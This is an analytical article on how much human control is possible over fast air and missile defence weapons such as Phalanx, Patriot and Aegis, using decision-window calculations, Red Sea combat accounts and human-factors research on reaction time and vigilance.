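# Human control of weapons that must fire within seconds, and the OODA loop in the debate about it

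## Fast defensive weapons and where the human stands in them

Fast defensive weapons are guns, missile batteries and launchers that protect a ship, base, city or vehicle by destroying incoming missiles, aircraft, rockets, mortar shells or drones. They have to fire within seconds of detecting an attack, so their builders have automated most of the work between the first radar echo and the shot, and in some settings all of it. Some crews approve each shot, some watch the machine and can stop it, and some finish their part before the attack begins.

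Automation in air defence is older than most of the debate about it. The think tank CNAS (2021) traces it to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, which pushed the US military to automate parts of its air defences. The threat of atomic attack then sped up the work. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE directed the air defence of the continental United States. It took in reports from radars around the edge of the country, generated a track for each target and showed operators which defences could reach it. The operators then gave the order to engage.

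The field has grown since. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, list twenty-eight systems that at least sixty states have operated. Their sources were manufacturers' brochures, ministry fact sheets and press reports, which they warn are often vague and sometimes contradictory. The warning matters for everything below because the orders under which a crew may let the weapon fire are mostly secret, even though how a radar follows a missile is mostly public knowledge.

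### Four kinds of weapon

Guns that shoot down missiles are the last layer of a warship's defence. The best known is Phalanx, a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with its own search and tracking radars. Until the late 1960s navies built air defences mainly against aircraft. Demand for a weapon that could hit a low, fast missile grew after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. The first Phalanx went to sea in 1980, and by 2017 the manufacturer had built about 850 for 24 states. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and a magazine of 1,550 rounds. A full magazine therefore lasts about twenty seconds in continuous fire.

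Area air defence protects a larger area and reaches targets farther away. Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links a powerful radar to computers and the ship's missiles. Patriot does a similar job on land for the US Army and about eighteen foreign buyers. A Patriot radar can track more than 100 potential targets at ranges beyond 100 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), and typically three operators sit in the engagement control station, the only crewed part of the unit.

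Bases on land face cheaper threats at shorter range. The US Navy adapted Phalanx to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, according to its engineering command, NAVSEA. The land version went to Iraq as early as 2005 and guarded the Green Zone in Baghdad. Germany's MANTIS was designed specifically to protect bases. It links up to six 35-millimetre guns to two sensor units and one command post, and each shell releases 152 tungsten pellets in front of the target. The German military wanted it for its camps in Afghanistan, and the manufacturer also offers it for use against drones.

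Active protection systems do the same for a single vehicle. Trophy, developed by the Israeli firm Rafael, is fitted to Israel's Merkava tanks. It uses small radars around the hull to detect an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit the tank, and if so fires a burst of metal projectiles at it. The attacker may be only a few hundred metres away, which leaves the crew no time to take part in the decision to fire, so their role is to have the system switched on.

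### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one complete use of a weapon against one target, from detecting the target to checking whether the shot hit. It has six steps. The radar *detects* an object. The computer joins successive echoes into a *track*, which gives the object's speed, height and heading, and from which it predicts the object's next position. A person or a machine *identifies* what the object is and whose it is. Weapon *assignment* determines which launcher or gun takes which target and in what order. The weapon *fires*. Finally, the crew or the computer *assesses* the result and either shoots again or moves on.

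Phalanx in automatic mode runs through all six without human help. Watts and Bode reproduce a published account of the sequence. The search radar picks up the threat at ten miles, and the software starts a track and gives it a priority. At five miles the software has confirmed the threat and the fire-control radar locks on. At about two miles the gun opens fire and keeps firing until it has dealt with the target, then swings to the next one or stops. The system can reportedly process six threats at once. While the gun is firing, its radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer measures how far the shells are missing by and corrects the aim. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes this as closed-loop fire control.

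The Navy's fact file appears to overstate the case when it calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that can do all of this by itself. Thales, which makes the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, says its weapon also handles the entire process from surveillance to destruction, including choosing the next target, and Russian manufacturers say much the same about theirs. The Navy and the manufacturers are all describing their own equipment, so none of them is neutral, but ship guns that can work alone are clearly not unique to the United States.

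The larger systems divide the steps differently. In Aegis, detection and tracking are automatic, and computers merge data from several sensors into one track for each object. According to NAVSEA's history of the system, operators select the weapon at the point of engagement. Patriot's computers detect, track, classify and recommend, and in the usual mode an operator makes the final decision. With MANTIS, operators in the command post first assess and classify the air situation and decide whether to activate the system, which then detects and engages targets without them. Once Trophy is on, the crew performs none of these steps.

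### Identification and rules of engagement

Of the six steps, identification is the one where a mistake kills the wrong people. The standard aid is identification friend or foe (IFF). A radio on the ship or at the battery sends a coded question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly and can rule it out as a target. A missing answer can't establish that the aircraft is hostile, because it could be an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded, or a civilian airliner with no military transponder.

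Crews and computers fill the gap with other evidence. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text for US Navy fire controlmen, explains how the Ship Self-Defense System combines the tracks of separate radars with IFF replies and with the radio and radar emissions that the ship's receivers pick up, and ranks threats on that basis. Patriot sends its IFF query automatically. The Patriot upgrade that the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, evaluated in 2018 included Mode 5, a more secure form of IFF, and other changes meant to improve identification. Phalanx, by contrast, can engage without help from other systems on the ship, so its evaluation of a threat can rest entirely on what its own sensors measure, such as how fast an object is closing.Phalanx shoots only at what has already come through every other defence, which reduces the risk of this approach, but a friendly aircraft on the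 wrong approach path is still in danger.

Rules of engagement are a different sort of control: orders from higher command that set when a unit may fire, at what, and on whose authority. A crew with a valid target and a working weapon may still lack permission to fire. Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how this happened to Patriot units in Iraq in 2003. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system, on and off, for more than 35 years. The Air Force has operational control of Patriot units, and after they shot down two friendly aircraft it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery then needed specific approval for every shot. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for approval, and that in practice the order took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force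 when he wrote.

A weapon's technical design does not determine how much its crew decides. With no change to the console, the operators of a Patriot battery may be allowed to fire on their own judgement or required to wait for orders over the radio.

### From manual to automatic

Most of these weapons have more than one operating mode. Phalanx has two, manual and automatic. In manual mode the system still searches, tracks and evaluates by itself, then recommends firing, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode it fires without waiting for the operator. Crews can operate and override it from a panel near the mount or from another in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct a warship in combat. Watts and Bode report that navies use the automatic mode when they judge that operators would have too little time to deliberate. The current version also has a camera,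 so an operator can look at a helicopter or a speedboat before engaging it.

Aegis can handle some targets automatically while leaving others to a person. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for the manuals of ship combat systems, requires the manuals to set out capabilities in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. Aegis crews move between these modes by means of doctrine statements, which are rules that operators enter into the computer so that it carries out a given action automatically if a track meets certain conditions, such as a speed, a height and a bearing. A person still has to decide what to do about any track that falls outside those conditions. In effect, the crew sets an engagement envelope in advance, meaning the limits of area, time, speed, height and target type within which the weapon may fire by itself. This gives the crew finer control than switching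 the whole system between manual and automatic, and it moves human judgement earlier, when the officers still have time to discuss it.

Operators can switch Patriot between semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and an operator can also abort the missile in flight. Identification has a separate setting, which can also be automatic or manual, so a crew can let the computer sort the tracks while keeping the decision to fire. Hawley criticises the automatic mode as nearly all or nothing, because it gives operators few points at which to influence what the computer is doing. Its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where few friendly objects fly and where commanders would have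 accepted almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace.

A weapon's mode is not enough to show how much control people have over its firing. After the first of the 2003 shoot-downs, commanders left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to allow a second look at each target. Nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, an order to make the launchers ready was an order to fire, even if the officer who gave it did not know that.

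The US Army no longer uses the automatic mode, though the function is still in the system. The Congressional Research Service gives the friendly-fire incidents as the reason. The decision is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that the semi-automatic mode gives too little support against ballistic missiles, because such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take direct part in. Perhaps the software has improved since 2017. Or perhaps an operator facing a ballistic missile now quickly approves what the computer recommends, with little basis for doing anything else, which would satisfy the rule but change little.

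On a warship, the captain has the authority to change the mode and can delegate it to the officer on watch in the combat information centre. A Patriot crew sets the mode on its console under orders from battalion and above. The table compares the modes.

| Weapon and mode | What the machine does alone | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Detects, tracks, evaluates, recommends | Fire the gun |
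| Phalanx, automatic | All six steps | Choose the mode; can override |
| Aegis with a doctrine statement | Detects and tracks everything; takes set actions against targets that meet the conditions | Write the conditions; handle every other target |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Detects, tracks, classifies, recommends | Authorise each engagement |
| Patriot, automatic | Everything up to and including launch | Can halt the launch or abort the missile |
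| MANTIS, once active | Detects, tracks, fires | Activate it beforehand; can shut it down |
| Trophy, once on | All six steps | Switch it on beforehand |

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for describing the human's role in these weapons comes from control engineering. A closed loop measures the result of its own action and uses the error to correct the next one, as a thermostat does with a heater. If a person does the measuring or the correcting, there is a human in the loop. The British Rapier missile had one in its optical mode. A soldier kept the crosshairs on the aircraft with a joystick, a computer compared that line of sight with the position of the missile's flares, and a transmitter sent the missile its corrections. The system could not steer the missile in this mode without the soldier. Phalanx closes the same kind of loop with a radar instead of a soldier.

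In the debate about weapons, "human in the loop" has come to mean that a person must give permission to use force, even if the person only presses a key. Human Rights Watch did much to spread this usage with "Losing Humanity", a report it published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2012. The report called robotic weapons "human-in-the-loop" if they select targets and use force only on a human command, "human-on-the-loop" if they do so under a human who can override them, and "human-out-of-the-loop" if they do so with no human input. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) matched these labels to semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous operation.

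A human is *in the loop* when the weapon fires only after a human approves the particular engagement. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a human watches and can stop it. Humans are *out of the loop* when the weapon selects targets and fires by itself and no human can approve or stop the particular engagement. A captain who ordered automatic mode an hour before the weapon fired did not approve that particular engagement, though the captain may well be held responsible for it.

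Some of these weapons are easy to classify. Patriot's operators are in the loop when it runs in semi-automatic mode, and Trophy's crew is out of the loop during the second or so that a rocket is in the air. Phalanx in automatic mode with a sailor at the console is harder to classify, although most people would readily say "on the loop" because there is a sailor with a screen and an override.

Suppose the approaching object is a friendly aircraft. To save it, the sailor has to see that the gun is going to fire, realise that the target is wrong, and hit the override before the gun opens fire at about two miles. The veto window is the time between the machine's signal that it will fire and the shot. If the aircraft is slow and the console shows the lock at five miles, an alert sailor may manage this, and is then on the loop as defined. If the object is closing at the speed of a missile, the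 veto window may be shorter than the time it takes to understand the display. The sailor then cannot stop the engagement and is out of the loop, even though the gun and its mode are the same.

The sailor's position can change during a single attack. Once the gun is firing at the wrong aircraft, the override still works and may save a second aircraft behind the first. Scharre calls this the human as fail-safe, someone who cannot prevent the failure but can limit the damage. He also warns that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives a distracted passenger at highway speed only "the illusion of control", and that a supervised weapon that works much faster than its operator can react may do great harm before anyone intervenes. His description of full autonomy therefore depends on time, since it covers any system whose operator cannot take corrective action "in sufficient time". Human Rights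 Watch similarly counted a weapon as fully autonomous in 2012 if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

The label therefore describes an engagement, and only loosely a weapon. A manufacturer that advertises a human on the loop is promising an override button, but not enough time to use it. Watts and Bode class the operator of the French Crotale missile system as on the loop, "but only in the form of a time-restricted veto". In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, Watts concedes that outsiders generally cannot tell whether a given system is an autonomous weapon, because they cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. The US Defense Department's directive classifies a weapon by whether, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The time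 available for a veto doesn't affect this test, so Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous however quickly the sailor can react.

People disagree about what these weapons prove. The United States has told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that states have used autonomous functions for decades, and those who take this view treat Phalanx and similar weapons as evidence that people can control an automatic weapon through limits set beforehand. Bode and Watts conclude instead from the same record that air defence has slowly accustomed militaries to supervisors who do not really control anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in 2026 that on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Others answer that a defender who waits for a human will lose the ship, and some of them cite the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the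 American fighter pilot John Boyd, which is different from the engineers' loop. Much of the disagreement depends on how many seconds are available, which all sides mention but few specify.

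## How much time a defender has to decide

The decision window is the time between getting a usable track of the threat and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. The veto window, from the machine's signal to the shot, has to fit inside the decision window because the machine can't signal a shot before it has a track, and a shot after the decision window closes is too late. A few distances and speeds are enough to estimate both.

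In this example, a warship's radar antenna stands 20 metres above the water, and an anti-ship missile approaches 5 metres above the waves. These figures and those that follow are illustrative round numbers.

### The radar horizon

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. From an antenna at height h, the line of sight touches the sea at a distance d, and together with the Earth's radius R it forms a right triangle, so (R + h)² = R² + d². Since h is tiny next to R, d comes to about √(2Rh). Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, which carries them a little past the geometric horizon, and engineers allow for this by multiplying the Earth's radius by 4/3. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the radar can first detect it when the two horizons meet, so the two distances add up. The engineering reference site RF Essentials gives the formula in this form.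 With the Earth's radius filled in, it reduces to:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres

For the example ship this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. The antenna's height accounts for 18.4 km of that, which is the distance at which the same radar could detect an object with no height. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* uses a rowboat as its example of such an object. The missile's height adds only 9.2 km, so flying even lower can't reduce the detection distance by more than that.

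The horizon sets the upper limit on warning time. Waves and weather can hide a small missile for longer, and the radar needs more than one echo to establish a track. If the antenna turns ten times a minute, the beam passes over the missile every six seconds, so collecting three echoes takes at least twelve seconds, during which a missile at 800 metres per second covers 9.6 km. According to the training text *Antenna Height And Speed*, turning the antenna faster reduces the maximum detection range because the beam spends less time on each target. Radars that steer the beam electronically, like the one in Aegis, can return to a new contact much sooner.

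### From detection to the last useful shot

The defender can't use the whole 27.6 km. An interceptor needs some distance to steer, and a missile that breaks up close to the ship can still damage it. Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, told Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, that large pieces can fly on for up to 500 metres. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile no closer than 2 km out. The interceptor takes 2.5 seconds to fly there, and the radar, computers and launcher together use up 8 seconds. Then:

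decision window = (detection distance − minimum intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − interceptor flight time − system delay

A missile at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, takes about 85 seconds to cover the 25.6 km between the horizon and the 2 km line. Subtracting 10.5 seconds leaves a window of about 75 seconds. A supersonic missile at 800 metres per second covers the same distance in 32 seconds, which leaves 21.5. The slower speed is realistic. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 km/h, or 305 metres per second, for cruise missiles of the type that Yemen's Houthi movement fires.

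Detection distance affects the time to decide most. Increasing it by ten per cent adds 9 seconds against the slow missile and 3.5 against the fast one. Missile speed matters almost as much, since a ten per cent increase removes 8 seconds for the slow missile and 3 for the fast one. The other inputs matter much less. Halving the system delay would give the crew four more seconds, which is a small gain in the slow missile's 75-second window but nearly a fifth of the fast missile's 21.5-second window.

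### Several missiles at once

In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more threats at once than the defender can handle one by one. If eight missiles come over the horizon together and one operator has to judge each of them, the 75 seconds shrink to about 9 per missile and the 21.5 seconds to under 3. The actual time would be even shorter, because the operator also has to move from one track to the next.

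More operators would help if they worked on different tracks. But the plans for Golden Dome, the US programme for a national missile defence, involve fewer operators. Defense One (2025) quotes a speaker named Wald on the hope that "smart fire control" will cut the number of people needed to close the loop from a dozen to two. An operator could also approve all eight shots with one action and so have the whole window for a single decision. But then nobody would have examined the eight tracks separately, and a friendly aircraft among them could be shot down.

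Slow drones can leave a crew just as little time per target if there are many of them. A drone that flies 50 metres high at 50 metres per second comes over the example ship's horizon at about 48 km, which gives the crew roughly fifteen minutes. With a hundred drones, one operator again has 9 seconds for each. Russia's raids on Ukraine in 2025 involved several hundred drones on some nights, but they were spread across the country over many hours, so the nightly total is a poor guide to how many any one crew faced.

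Grigoraș and Mușat, both from an officers' academy, argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that existing counter-drone systems make the problem worse. Operators have to analyse each radar track by hand and activate the defences against each target separately, and the rest of a swarm can pass while they do so. Grigoraș and Mușat would leave identification to people and automate the choice of weapon and the firing. They give no measurements of how fast operators work, so their argument relies on the same kind of arithmetic as the figures above.

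### Time to decide, time to veto, time for neither

The veto window is the distance the target covers between the machine's signal and the shot, divided by the target's speed. If the Phalanx console clearly shows the lock at five miles and the operator treats that as the signal, the target still has three miles (4.8 km) to cover before the gun fires. That gives the operator 48 seconds against an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, 16 seconds against the slow missile and 6 against the fast one. The operator has no veto window if the first clear signal is the sound of the gun.

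A designer can lengthen the veto window by making the machine wait before it fires. But waiting uses up the decision window, and a weapon that has only a few seconds to begin with doesn't have time to wait.

A crew defending a ship with a gun has only seconds to decide. If the gun reaches 1.5 km, a missile that enters its range will hit the ship in 5 seconds at 300 metres per second and in about 2 seconds at 800, and the burst itself takes part of that time. The radar has tracked the missile from the horizon, so in principle the crew could decide earlier. But the gun is the last layer of defence, and the crew may learn very late that the outer layers have missed. If an interceptor fails 2 km from the ship, the crew has less than 7 seconds before the slower missile hits and 2.5 seconds before the faster one does. A tank crew has even less time, because a rocket fired from 100 metres away at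 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second.

These cases fall into three groups, according to what happens if the person does nothing. If the person has time to decide, the weapon can wait for approval and will not fire without it. If there is time only to veto, the weapon has to fire unless someone stops it. If there is time for neither, the outcome depends on what people set up beforehand.

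| Attack | Time available | What is left for a person to do |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 75 s | Decide |
| One missile at 800 m/s | 21.5 s | Decide, with a prepared crew |
| Eight missiles at 300 m/s, one operator | 9 s each | Decide at the very limit; otherwise veto |
| Eight missiles at 800 m/s, one operator | Under 3 s each | Veto at best |
| Missile within a gun's 1.5 km range | 5 s or 2 s to impact | Veto at best |
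| Rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 m | 0.3 s | Neither |

The boundaries in the table are approximate. They depend on how quickly a person can understand a display and act on it, which takes much longer than pressing a button in response to an expected signal.

### What crews reported from the Red Sea

The best public evidence on real decision times comes from the Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping that began in the autumn of 2023. Much of it concerns anti-ship ballistic missiles, which climb high and then descend on the target, so the radar horizon hardly limits how early a ship can detect them. In a CBS broadcast of February 2024, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that the missiles travel at about Mach 5 and that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot. Commander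 Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason gave the same decision time and added that his crew could detect the missiles one to two minutes out.

Together, the two figures imply that the captain gets at most a quarter of the warning time, and possibly less than a tenth. At least 45 seconds go to other tasks, presumably tracking the missile, working out where it will come down and flying an interceptor to meet it far from the ship. The example above allowed only 10.5 seconds for these tasks, which may be reasonable for a low missile that the ship hits 2 km away but is far too little for a ballistic one. The windows of 75 and 21.5 seconds are probably somewhat too long as well.

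Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney gave a similar range, "nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024). In that time his team had to establish whether the missile was coming towards them and whether their weapons could reach it, and then make sure that no sailor was out on deck. *US Navy faces its most intense combat since World War II* (Gambrell) reports that sailors on USS Laboon sometimes had seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire. None of the officers defined exactly when the time starts and ends, and they were speaking to journalists about a campaign that had gone well for them. Still, their accounts agree closely enough to make ten to twenty seconds a reasonable estimate for one engagement of this kind.

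The crews had enough time because they had done much of the thinking beforehand. In *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, Stancy reports that Robertson described his sailors' reactions as instinctual and said they were carrying out "pre-planned responses". A captain with nine seconds can check whether the situation matches a plan, but has no time to make a new one.

The Red Sea attacks are a weaker test of saturation than their totals suggest. Carney faced 19 threats on 19 October 2023, but over several hours. On 26 December, Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles in ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. Another 21 came on 9 January 2024, but several ships and aircraft shared the work of stopping them. If each decision takes nine seconds, one captain could deal with eight of the slow missiles in the 75-second window, but only two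 of the fast ones in 21.5 seconds. None of these accounts describes a crew approving eight shots in a row at that pace.

### The Gravely intercept

CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region, reported that the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea at about 11:30 at night on 30 January 2024, and that the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. It did not say which weapon the ship used or how close the missile came. US officials told CNN that the ship's Phalanx gun had destroyed the missile about a mile from the ship. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) cites a senior defence official who confirmed that the ship had used the gun.

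Schuster estimated for CNN that the missile was flying at about 600 miles per hour and was some 4 seconds from impact when it broke up, after the gun had fired for 2 to 3 seconds. At that speed, a missile covers a mile in 6 seconds. His estimates are consistent with the gun opening fire at about a mile and the missile breaking up roughly two seconds later. The engagement took place within the few seconds predicted by the gun calculation.

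It is less clear why the missile got within a mile of the ship. Lendon notes that American warships had stopped earlier Houthi missiles with interceptors that work at eight miles or more, and a missile at 600 miles per hour takes about 42 seconds to fly from eight miles to one. The official who spoke to Military Times declined to say why the ship had to use the gun. The radar may have picked up the missile late, an interceptor may have missed, or somebody may have hesitated. Each explanation would have different implications for human control, and the public evidence does not favour any of them. It is also unclear from Lendon's account whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode.

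### Missiles on the way up

The most detailed published timetable is for a weapon that does not exist yet, an interceptor in orbit that could in principle hit an intercontinental missile during its boost phase. In this phase, the first minutes of flight, the missile is an attractive target because its engines burn brightly and it still carries its warhead. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study by physicists for the American Physical Society, calculates how this would work against two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the faster-burning, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18.

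| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch with confidence | 45 s | 30 s |
| Earliest possible shot | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful intercept | 285 s | 165 s |
| Left for decision and interceptor flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors needed against one missile, no time to decide | 400 | 1,600 |
| Interceptors needed against one missile, 30 s to decide | 500 | 3,600 |

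The defender has about two minutes, compared with a destroyer captain's nine seconds, but the interceptor needs almost all of that time to reach its target. Every second spent deciding shortens the distance it can cover. The area one interceptor can guard is roughly proportional to the square of that distance, so the defender needs many more in orbit to have one in the right place. Against the Hwasong-18, taking 30 seconds to decide cuts the flight time from 120 seconds to 90. If reach were proportional to flight time, this would raise the number of interceptors needed by a factor of 1.8. The study's figures give 2.25, probably because an interceptor spends the first part of its flight accelerating.

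Lamb and colleagues estimate that a constellation of 400 interceptors would cost 8 to 13 billion dollars. At the same price per interceptor, the 2,000 extra interceptors that provide thirty seconds of decision time against a single Hwasong-18 would cost 40 to 65 billion. They say cheap commercial launches could lower such costs by a factor of ten or more, but doubt that the savings would apply to a weapon that has to be extremely reliable.

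Even the thirty seconds may leave little time to deliberate. In *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk to fellow physicists, Lamb (2026) said that a defence would usually need at least that long just to establish that the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack course. A Russian missile could reach Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. If the sensors need 45 seconds before any shot is possible and the assessment takes 30 more, the interceptor has 75 seconds to fly. Lamb warned that so little time raises the risk of firing by mistake.

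The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* gives a similar range, roughly 100 to 200 seconds for the decision and the flight together. It draws on the physicists' study, and Grego works for the organisation, so it is not independent support. Lamb openly criticises the project as provocative and dangerous. But the timings depend mainly on how long rockets burn and how soon sensors can detect them, so a supporter of the programme would have to start from similar numbers.

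The US government has not decided whether to build the interceptors. Breaking Defense's *Space based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) reports that twelve firms are competing to develop them. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* that he will not produce the boost-phase version unless it is affordable and scalable. The need for affordability works against human control, because the cheapest constellation leaves no time for a person to decide.

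### What shortens the window and what lengthens it

The attacker chooses the missile's speed and height and the size of the salvo, and can also interfere with the defender's radar. Jamming floods the receiver with noise, so the radar can pick out the missile's echo only at shorter range. If jamming halves the example ship's detection distance to 13.8 km, the window falls from 75 seconds to 29 against the slow missile and from 21.5 to about 4 against the fast one. The window shrinks by more than half because the interceptor's flight and the system delay take as long as before. On land, hills block the radar's view as the horizon does at sea, and Grigoraș and Mușat note that attackers use terrain to delay detection.

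The best way for a defender to gain time is to use a sensor away from the ship. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km against the same missile flying at 5 metres. If the aircraft can detect so small a target at that range and pass the track to the ship, the crew has nearly thirteen minutes against the slow missile and more than four and a half against the fast one. The gain is smaller if the attacker launches from closer, as the Houthis could in the narrow southern Red Sea. 19FortyFive's *Could the Houthis Hit a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier with a Missile?* reports that a US rear admiral credited the Navy's record there partly to its network of air, surface and space sensors, but it gives no figure for the time gained.

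Warning can also come before there is a missile to track. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told CBS that his ships would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and then come under attack five or ten minutes later. The drone's appearance gives a captain time to call the crew to their stations and choose the weapon's mode, but it doesn't lengthen the decision window for the missile that follows, which starts only when the ship begins tracking that missile.

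Layered defence has a more mixed effect. Weapons with different ranges give the crew a second chance if the first shot misses, but the crew must fire that first shot earlier. If the example ship's crew plans to hit the missile at 12 km instead of 2 km, an interceptor of the same speed as before must fly for 15 seconds. The window for the first decision then shrinks from 75 seconds to 29 against the slow missile. Against the fast missile there is no window, because the crew would have to fire more than three seconds before the ship's own radar could give them a track.

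## What a human supervisor can do in seconds

A destroyer captain with nine to fifteen seconds has ample time to press a button, but judging whether to press it takes longer than pressing it. Experimental psychologists have been measuring the difference since the Second World War. In experiments, people who supervise a machine often know less about the task than people who do it themselves, and they tend to step in late or not at all when the machine fails.

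Several separate weaknesses limit what a human supervisor can do in seconds. Even an alert person needs time to react to a clear signal. Someone who has been watching instead of acting may not understand the situation when it suddenly matters, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People also lose attention when they watch a quiet screen, and they tend to accept an answer a computer has already given them. A remedy has to fit the particular weakness, since a louder alarm shortens reaction time but does not correct misplaced trust in the computer.

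### Reaction time

Pressing a key when an expected light comes on takes about a quarter of a second. When someone must choose between several responses, the time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of choices (Hick's law). Taking over from a machine takes longer still, because a person must notice the signal, work out what it means, choose a response and get their hands into position.

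Most of the evidence on how long a person needs to take over from a machine comes from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. In each study the car drove itself until an alarm or an event on the road required the driver to take over. The take-over time ran from that moment until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

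Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. In one experiment they only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds. In another they had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds. In studies that compared short and long time limits, the longer limit added 1.35 seconds on average. Holding a phone or another device added about as much. Drivers who had already been through one takeover were a second faster the next time. Drivers also responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alarm they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, although few studies tested this.

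Drivers cannot be assumed to take over safely in 2.72 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that such figures are averages, that individual drivers can be much slower, and that the collisions happen among the slow ones. They add that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews that did consider quality. One judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate.

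The Phalanx operator had 16 seconds to veto firing at the slow missile and 6 seconds for the fast one. Either is long enough for a sailor who only has to hit the override when a buzzer sounds. If the sailor first has to identify the object, he or she probably needs at least as long as a driver needs to take over well from an automated car. If so, 16 seconds might be enough, but 6 would not be.

### Losing track of the situation

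The engineer Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Automation can weaken all three. An operator who identifies an aircraft by hand has to take in its speed, height and heading, while one who reads the label "hostile" can skip them and then has to start from the beginning if the label is wrong.

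Endsley and David Kaber tested how this depends on which part of a task the computer does. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people performed a simulated control task that consisted of monitoring a display, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. The experiment varied which of these functions the computer did, and the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option. When the automation failed, however, people who had not been doing this themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice lowered participants' workload and raised their situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

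So automation does not always leave people less aware. But an earlier experiment with a navigation task found, as critics of automation expect, that people with low situation awareness took longer to decide after an expert system failed. In a later comparison of three aids for a supervisory task, people had trouble returning to manual work mainly after using the most automated aid.

Weapon supervisors have a narrower job than most of these participants had. A sailor supervising a Phalanx gun only has to stop it, not take over the aiming in mid-burst, so a loss of manual skill matters less than it would for an airline pilot. But the sailor must still recognize within a few seconds that a particular target is the wrong one, which requires situation awareness.

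### Vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it during the Second World War because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts. He had servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours. Now and then it made a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw one. The men missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session.

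Lapses in vigilance are distinct from poor situation awareness. Mackworth's men missed the signal even though they understood their task. An operator with poor situation awareness can watch a screen closely and still misunderstand what it shows. The remedies also differ. Shorter watches, rotation between tasks and advance warning all help with vigilance. Houthi surveillance drones gave American crews in the Red Sea such a warning.

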